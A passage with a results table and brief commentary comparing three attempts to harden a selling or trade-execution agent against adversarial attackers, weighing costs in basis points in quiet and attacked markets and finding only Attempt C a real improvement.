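| Before hardening | 2.15 | – | 2.65 | 0.50 |
| Attempt A | 2.20 | 2.25 | 2.65 | 0.45 |
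| Attempt B | 2.60 | 2.62 | 2.65 | 0.05 |
| Attempt C | 2.25 | 2.35 | 2.40 | 0.15 |

Attempt A learned little beyond how to beat the attackers it trained against. Attempt B has the smallest response loss only because it sells badly even when nobody is attacking it, and it costs the firm as much under attack as the original seller did. Attempt C is the only real improvement. It costs 0.10 basis points more in a quiet market and saves 0.25 under attack, so it is worth using if the firm expects attacks more than about 29% of the time.
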